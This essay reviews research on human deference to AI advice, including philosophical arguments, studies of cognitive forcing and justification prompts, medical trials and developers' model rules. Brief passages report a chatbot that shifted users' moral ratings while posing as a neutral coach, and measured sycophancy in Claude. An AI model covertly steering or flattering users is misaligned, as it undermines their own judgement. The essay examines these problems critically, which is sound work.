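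Aristotelians have a further reason to object to habitually deferring to AI. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) attributes to Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman the view that exercising practical wisdom is part of a good human life, as well as a means to good decisions. On this view, Gary would lose something by deferring even if he never made a mistake. Yang replies that people will stay involved because AI can't bear responsibility for them. That seems optimistic, given how many people already ask chatbots to judge their partners.

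### The dignity of both people

Hills and Howell are mainly concerned with the person who defers. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that deferring can also wrong the person the decision affects, even if the AI always agrees with human experts. She has in mind high-stakes decisions where the two people already have duties to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient.

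People in these positions owe each other "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. Susienka believes this respect requires someone to *bear the moral weight* of the decision, by appreciating what it will mean for this particular person's life and taking responsibility for it. An AI can't do that, and a judge who merely reports the AI's output isn't doing it either.

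Susienka thinks the judge's dignity suffers as well. She borrows John Dewey's idea of "effective responsibility", a sense that one's own participation helps shape one's society. Judges who have to apply a law themselves keep facing the question of whether it is a good law. Someone who personally orders forty poor claimants to repay gifts from relatives may be more likely to start doubting the rule than someone who forwards forty recommendations.

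Susienka thinks this objection applies even to a single case. Leila has only one appeal, so it is no comfort to her that the judge usually pays attention. Susienka considers the general practice worse, because it would gradually distort how people see themselves and each other. But she allows exceptions. For example, she would not necessarily refuse an AI judge to someone who preferred one after biased courts had mistreated them.

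The obvious reply is that people have a right to a better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Cox (2026) calls this the "Better Decision Argument". If Leila is one of the 190 claimants whose cases the AI would get right and the judge would get wrong, she might gladly give up some recognition for a year's income. Cox also points out that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, and uses this to question the claim that only human judges can give people the explanations they deserve.

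Susienka also claims that an AI would judge people by statistics about others like them, although they deserve to have someone see them as individuals. A simple risk score may work that way, but an AI that has read Leila's entire file might consider more facts about her than a judge who has twenty minutes for her case.

Still, her main argument is stronger against these replies than it first appears, because it allows people to use the AI. She objects to people reporting its conclusion without endorsing it as their own. A judge could read the AI's analysis, come to agree with it and take responsibility for the decision.

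### Sound decisions that add up

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas Smith considers an adviser of this kind in *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay posted in November 2026. He accepts that it is often rational to follow advice that is reliably better than one's own judgement. But he worries that people who do so throughout a career, in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation, may lose the abilities that meaningful human control depends on.

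In his essay on enlightenment, Kant blamed people for their immaturity if they had enough understanding but lacked the courage to use it. He mocked the comfort of having a book to understand things for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. He urged them to have the courage to think for themselves.

Thomas Smith argues that laziness and fear don't explain why people defer to a better adviser. The judge in Leila's court is neither lazy nor afraid, and was right to follow the AI each time. Encouraging the judge to be braver wouldn't help, because overruling the AI more often would give more claimants the wrong decision.

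The process could also reinforce itself. The table shows how disagreements between the judge and the AI change with the accuracy of either one, again assuming that their mistakes are unrelated.

| AI's accuracy | Judge's accuracy alone | Disagreements per 1,000 appeals | Disagreements in which the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 230 | 40 (17%) |
| 95% | 60% | 410 | 30 (7%) |
| 99% | 80% | 206 | 8 (4%) |

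If years of following the AI reduced the judge's accuracy to 60%, the judge would have even more reason to follow it. No particular appeal would give the judge a reason to stop. This objection applies only to the habit of deferring, since each act of deference was correct.

One reason to keep our own ability to judge, even when an AI judges better, is that the AI could get worse. Suppose a software update cut its accuracy from 95% to 70%. A judge with 80% accuracy who still formed an independent view would find that disagreements with the AI had risen from 230 to 380 per 1,000 cases. For a judge with 60% accuracy, they would rise only from 410 to 460, which would be easy to miss, and a judge who no longer formed a view would have no disagreements to notice.

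### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Thomas Smith gives two separate grounds for preserving human judgement. When people decide about their own affairs, they may weigh the value of taking part against other considerations for themselves. A man choosing between two careers might want to work it out alone or prefer to follow a good AI, and he wrongs nobody either way.

When an official decides for someone else, whether to defer to an AI depends on that person's claim to a decision by an answerable office. In court, this claim belongs to the litigant, not the judge, so the judge can't ignore the AI merely because judges value their independence, or hand over the decision just because the work is tiring.

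A doctor may be in either position. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, and a doctor who overruled more accurate software out of pride would put the patient at risk. Whether an elderly patient should spend his last months having chemotherapy is largely a question about his own life. He may ask the doctor or an AI what to do and decide to follow the answer without much thought. But the doctor shouldn't defer to the AI on his behalf while he is able to decide. If he is unconscious and has left no instructions, the doctor is deciding for someone else and is in much the same position as the judge.

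If Leila holds the claim to an answerable decision, perhaps she can give it up and choose the AI, as Susienka would sometimes allow. That seems fair if she has a real choice, but it would be less fair if the alternative were to wait two years for a hearing.

### Adopting an analysis or merely signing it

Accuracy and judicial independence seem to conflict, since an independent judge will sometimes reject a correct recommendation. Thomas Smith's solution is to require the judge to adopt the machine's analysis, not merely sign it. A judge who has adopted an analysis should presumably be able to give its reasons as their own, say which facts would have changed the result, and answer an objection from Leila's lawyer without consulting the AI again. Adopting the analysis in this way is no longer deference by Howell's definition. It also meets Hills's requirement that the judge understand the decision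 and Susienka's that a person bear the weight of it.

How much accuracy the court loses this way depends on how well the judge responds to the analysis. Suppose that reading it changes the judge's mind in 150 of the 190 cases where only the AI was right, but also in 20 of the 40 where only the judge was right. In another 10 cases, both were wrong. The judge then makes 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 mistakes per 1,000 appeals, compared with 200 without the AI and 50 if the judge always followed it. The court would accept 20 more wrong decisions than if the judge always followed the AI, in return for having a judge who can answer for every decision.

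That loss looks acceptable, but the numbers are invented, and the real loss could be larger. The experiments on chatbots suggest that people sometimes accept a fluent explanation without evaluating it well, so a judge could sincerely adopt analyses that a more careful reader would reject.

Some of the conflict also remains. In this example, the judge reads the AI's reasoning and still disagrees with it in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 40 of them. The judge should take the AI's record as a reason to look again. If the judge still disagrees, Enoch's argument favours following the AI, because it is twice as likely to be right. But the judge can't honestly adopt an analysis that they believe is mistaken, so Smith's principle seems to require them to follow their own judgment.

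Smith's answer is more convincing for a public court, as long as such cases are rare. Leila can appeal against a judge's reasons, but a judge who deferred to the AI while privately disagreeing would have to defend its decision with reasons they rejected. Enoch's answer is better where nobody is owed an explanation. Someone deciding which charity to support can reasonably follow a proven adviser even if its reasoning doesn't convince them.

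### Who chooses the questions

A judge can adopt an AI's analysis in good faith and still leave an important part of the decision to the AI. Thomas Smith warns that systems that prepare the record can determine, before any official exercises judgement, which questions come up.

Suppose an AI summarises Leila's file and presents the issue as whether repayment would cause her hardship. It leaves out a letter from the agency telling her that gifts from family didn't count. The judge studies the evidence on hardship, agrees with the AI that she could afford small instalments, and writes a thoughtful decision. Nobody considers whether it is fair to punish her for believing the agency.

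Smith points out that reviewing outcomes won't reveal this. If the senior judges on the panel worked from the same summary, they would reach the same conclusion and count the decision as correct. Someone would have to read the original file, without knowing what the AI had treated as relevant, to discover that there was another question to ask.

He concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design, and expects the benefits to become harder to measure as AI improves. In the table, a judge who is 80% accurate is right and the AI wrong in 40 of every 1,000 appeals when the AI is 95% accurate, but in only 8 when it is 99% accurate. A court that counted only the mistakes its judges could catch would have less and less reason to pay them to read the files, though its count would not include the letter missing from Leila's summary.

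## Designs that keep people deliberating

The judge in Leila's case never saw the agency's letter because an AI had already decided what the case was about. If the court's software had made the judge open the file and write down the questions it raised before seeing any summary, the judge would have framed the case alone and might have found the letter. Designers can leave any step of a decision to the person, and which steps they leave affects how much people think, how long they take and how often they are right.

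### Assistants that answer and assistants that ask

An artificial moral assistant is an AI system meant to help people make moral decisions. Philosophers proposed them well before chatbots could hold a conversation. In the simplest design, the assistant gives a verdict. James Gips suggested in 1995 that people could take guidance from machines, which might reason about morality better than people because machines are impartial, consistent and never tired.

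In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an assistant that applies the user's own values. The user chooses a set of values, within limits set by moral experts. The assistant then recommends what those values imply and warns the user about biases. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a *Socratic* assistant, which has no values built in and leaves the decision to the user. It supplies facts, asks what the user means by a word and points out contradictions. The nurse who wonders whether to report a colleague's dosing error might get these responses:

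| Assistant | Possible response | What the nurse still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gives verdicts | "Report it." | Decides whether to follow the advice |
| Applies the user's values | "You ranked patient safety above loyalty, so report it." | Ranks the values beforehand, then decides whether to follow the advice |
| Socratic | "What do you think you owe the next patient?" | Weighs the reasons and decides |

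The second design avoids imposing anyone else's morality, but Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, worry that it would be an echo chamber. It helps people live up to the values they already have, even bad ones. Limiting the permitted values brings back the question of whose morality to use. Still, a nurse who ranks patient safety first on a calm afternoon has deliberated about something important, and may be glad of the reminder at the end of a long shift.

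Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend the Socratic design in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. If you want a friend to know that it's raining, you can tell them, so that they depend on your word, or point at the window, so that they can use their own eyes. They call an assistant that tells people what is right an *authority machine*, and one that gets people to see it for themselves an *inspiration machine*. They think only an inspiration machine can improve people morally, because they take moral improvement to mean having better motives. Someone who obeys a verdict has the same motives as before, so they will be no better a person if the service goes down.

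Inspiration also works when the source is unreliable. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot doesn't need a proven moral record to mention something worth considering either. This only partly avoids the problem of how anyone could check such a record. The biologist could confirm her mistake, but a nurse may have no comparable way to test a moral suggestion that merely sounds good.

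Asking questions can also steer people. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that asking "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can assert a moral view. The chatbot that shifted people's moral ratings in Hong Kong did so in large part by asking questions while posing as a neutral coach. Even an honest Socratic assistant has to choose which questions to ask. If it asks the nurse about the next patient and never about the colleague's job, it has more or less recommended that the nurse report the colleague.

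Landes and colleagues think the user's attitude matters as much as the form of the output. An assertion can prompt thought if people grapple with it, and even a question can work as an order if they don't. That seems right, but designers can only partly control those attitudes, and people generally expect software to make choices easier. An assistant could at least raise considerations on both sides, whichever way the user is leaning.

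### How well language models can play the part

Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to test whether language models can produce the reasoning that a moral assistant needs. One case concerns Lucas, a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model starts from an abstract value, such as sanctity, and finds a rule that would express it in this case, perhaps "uphold the sanctity of life". It then checks whether a possible action, such as assisting the patient, would satisfy that rule. Galatolo and colleagues call finding the rule the abductive step and applying it the deductive step.

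Models had to do both steps themselves and also judge reasoning that GPT-4o had written. Human judges had already rated the GPT-4o reasoning. The overall score is

score = 0.5*F* + 0.5*G* − 10*E*/1.5

where *F* measures how well the model's judgements match the human ones, *G* is the percentage of its own reasoning that passes, and *E* is its average error when rating how convincing an argument is. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, had an *F* of 52.2, a *G* of 83.4 and an *E* of 0.84, which gives about 62. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters was almost level with it, and the smallest Llama model scored about 25. All the models found it harder to judge how a value turns into a rule than to judge how a rule applies.

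The high marks for the models' own reasoning are somewhat doubtful, because they came from a small language model whose marks matched the human judges' only 75% of the time when the researchers tested it. It passed 98% of Gemma's rule applications, but some of those passes are probably mistakes.

Galatolo and colleagues did not test closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or models trained to reason at length before answering. Current models would probably score much higher on AMAeval, but nobody seems to have published their results. A higher score wouldn't show that a model keeps people deliberating. The benchmark involves no users, so it doesn't measure whether people would follow a model's moral reasoning, however good, or skip to the conclusion.

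*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for a moral assistant and rated a "Virtue Exemplar" the most suitable overall. The Socratic persona did well on reasoning but lacked emotional attunement. The paper therefore recommends the exemplar as the default, with a switch to Socratic questioning when users ask to explore their values. This may well make the assistant more pleasant, but it won't necessarily help users reason better, because they may treat an exemplar as an authority.

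### Answering before the advice arrives

There is much more evidence about designs for ordinary judgements than about moral assistants. Many of these designs use *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people so that they have to think before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a team might have to run through a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out".

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to ask for its advice, and some had to wait for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation and none of these steps. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

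Explanations alone are a poor way to keep people deliberating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that they can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. They may therefore not reduce overreliance on moral questions, where checking an argument properly can be as hard as answering the question.

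Forcing designs don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the drone experiments, people reached their own answer first and still abandoned it when a robot disagreed at random. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, people had to ask for the AI's advice, but they still almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they could consult it.

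Two medical trials from 2026 show the possible benefits and drawbacks of answering before seeing an AI's answer. In the first, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Forty-three doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 27 saw the analysis first. In both groups, the AI then compared the doctor's analysis with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

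| How the case was diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. They were also about a minute faster per case, though that difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. Doctors who answer first may become attached to their answer, which is a disadvantage when the AI is the better diagnostician. Seeing the AI's analysis afterwards raised these doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

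The doctors' answers also influenced the AI's. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when doctors went first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Doctors who thought they were getting a second opinion were therefore often seeing their own diagnoses repeated. Designers could avoid much of this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

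The other trial, reported in Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten cases. All of them answered before seeing advice from ChatGPT. The groups differed only in the information the software gave them about responsibility.

| What the software told physicians | Final diagnoses that were correct |
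|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| A reminder of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians in advance that they would take all the blame did not improve their accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that naming an accountable person will improve decisions. A reminder at the moment of disagreement improved accuracy considerably and brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Physicians who got the reminder changed their diagnosis more often than those who were told nothing, so they may have benefited mainly from taking good advice. With only 24 physicians in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, and Liu and Wu warn that people might ignore the reminders over time.

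### Making people give reasons

The benefits official who approved Leila's suspension had to justify only overruling the AI. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested what happens when people also have to justify accepting an AI's suggestions. In a data science class, 129 students wrote a short research proposal and got eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. One cited a misapplied or invented theory with fake references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. Every student accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only half had to write down why.

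Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted slightly more of the good ones (86% compared with 81%), so they hadn't just become more likely to reject suggestions in general. Having to give reasons also raised the median time spent deciding from two minutes to nearly five among students who didn't accept every suggestion.

Many of the reasons were weak. Students accepted bad suggestions because they were "worth adding" or provided "extra evidence", and some rejected every bad suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. Perhaps the requirement helped mainly by slowing people down. A benefits agency that adopted it might make fewer mistakes, but Leila would learn little from her file if the only reason recorded there was "reasonable".

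What a prompt asks also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest got no prompts. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed reliably from people with no prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people with no prompts. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so designers can't rely on users to identify which prompts work.

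### Showing both sides, or showing nothing

An AI can also withhold its conclusion. Chatbots usually give one answer, and Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that this can hide other perspectives. Search engines at least return a list of sources for people to compare. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose that medical AI should show doctors contrasting considerations instead of telling them what to do. The doctor would then have to weigh those considerations, but the AI would still choose which ones to show. A balanced summary of Leila's hardship could have left out the agency's letter just as easily.

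Another approach is to tell people when to doubt an AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, along with a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. This is a practical way to direct limited attention, but it relies on machines to spot possible errors. Physicians might learn to think only when the light is red, and miss any error that all three models share.

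An AI can also give no advice on some decisions, leaving people to work through them on their own. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every decision in a series of financial decisions with one that openly advised on only some. They chose at random which decisions would get no advice, and all the advice given was sound. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because constantly reconciling advice with their own views is tiring. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less of it. They may have been thinking for themselves, but they were turning down good advice.

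Designs that force people to think seem to help people who already like thinking the most. Buçinca and colleagues found larger benefits for people with a high need for cognition, and the designs in the psychiatric experiment failed particularly among people with a low need. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking were already less likely to follow a chatbot when it was wrong. So a forcing design could improve the average while doing little for the people who defer most. The justification requirement had a similar weakness, since the students who accepted everything spent only about two minutes in total on the eight decisions and reasons.

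### Exercises for people who oversee AI

Training might help people who don't respond to prompts, but training in how to use AI isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians, all with this training. Those who got flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice.

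In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Silvia Crafa and Teresa Scantamburlo describe training in moral judgement. The idea comes from how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants read about a particular AI system and privately write down what worries them and what they would recommend. Then they sit in a circle and read their notes aloud, without explanation or comment, while everyone else writes down what they hear. Each person picks one recommendation from somebody else. In the full version, small groups then agree on a shortlist.

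Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students. The employees spent half a day considering an AI assistant that their company was testing. One feared losing "the uniqueness of one's own thinking", and another that colleagues would talk to each other less. They rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and the company used the results to develop the assistant further. The researchers at the workshop considered a fictional university's AI tutor and tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". People seem to deliberate better about a system that affects them.

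These exercises give people practice at noticing problems, finding options and listening, which most of the interfaces leave out. But the pilots had no comparison groups, and nobody measured whether participants later oversaw an AI better. Participants also considered whether and how to use a system, which is a different task from approving 120 recommendations. An afternoon of reflection won't give an official more time for each file.

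### Groups that deliberate through an AI

AI can also help people deliberate together. In Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs distinguishes three roles for AI in political deliberation. It can support a discussion between people, take part in it, or replace it, for example when "digital twins" of citizens debate each other. Even in a supporting role, an AI can distort a discussion by misrepresenting someone's view in a summary.

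The best-known experiments on AI in this supporting role tested the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group could agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system produced a revised version by the same process.

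People preferred the AI's statements to those written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to the critics in the minority, so the system did more than repeat the majority's view. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better.

In this design, people still form an opinion, criticise a proposal and judge the result, but the AI takes over listening to opponents and answering them. According to Carnegie Council, Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, criticised radio and television because people could only receive ideas from them. Participants in these experiments did contribute ideas, but they addressed them to a machine. A group could reach agreement this way without anyone having to give an opponent a reason face to face.

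Larger projects have tended to involve less conversation. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for their area's future and voted on each other's proposals on the platform Polis. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. Far more people took part than could fit in a town hall, and the summary showed officials a surprising amount of agreement. But voting on short statements requires much less of people than a discussion does. This kind of voting collects opinions well, but there is little evidence yet that it improves them.

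### What developers tell their models

Most people who ask an AI for moral advice use a general chatbot, so its developer's rules may matter more than any specialised design. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect a whole society. In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

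Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. This standard is sensible for code but harder to apply when someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, because a person who has stopped reflecting on a question may not be in a good position to say what they would endorse.

Evidence that models follow such rules is limited. *HumanAgencyBench*, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether models, for example, encourage users to learn and leave important decisions to them. It found low to moderate support for users' agency overall. Anthropic's models scored best on average but worst on avoiding attempts to change users' values. The test came before the new constitution and used one language model to grade the others, so it is weak evidence about current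 models. But it suggests that a model can encourage people to think and still push them towards a conclusion, as critics of Socratic assistants would expect.

Anthropic's figures on sycophancy from after it published the constitution are mixed. Claude was sycophantic much more often about relationships than in personal guidance overall. Low sycophancy also isn't the same as encouraging independent thought, because a blunt verdict can displace as much deliberation as a flattering one.

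Anthropic and OpenAI have also built something close to a Socratic assistant. In 2025, both companies introduced learning modes in which their chatbots guide students with questions and hints before giving an answer. Students choose whether to use these modes and can switch back to the ordinary chatbot whenever the questions annoy them.
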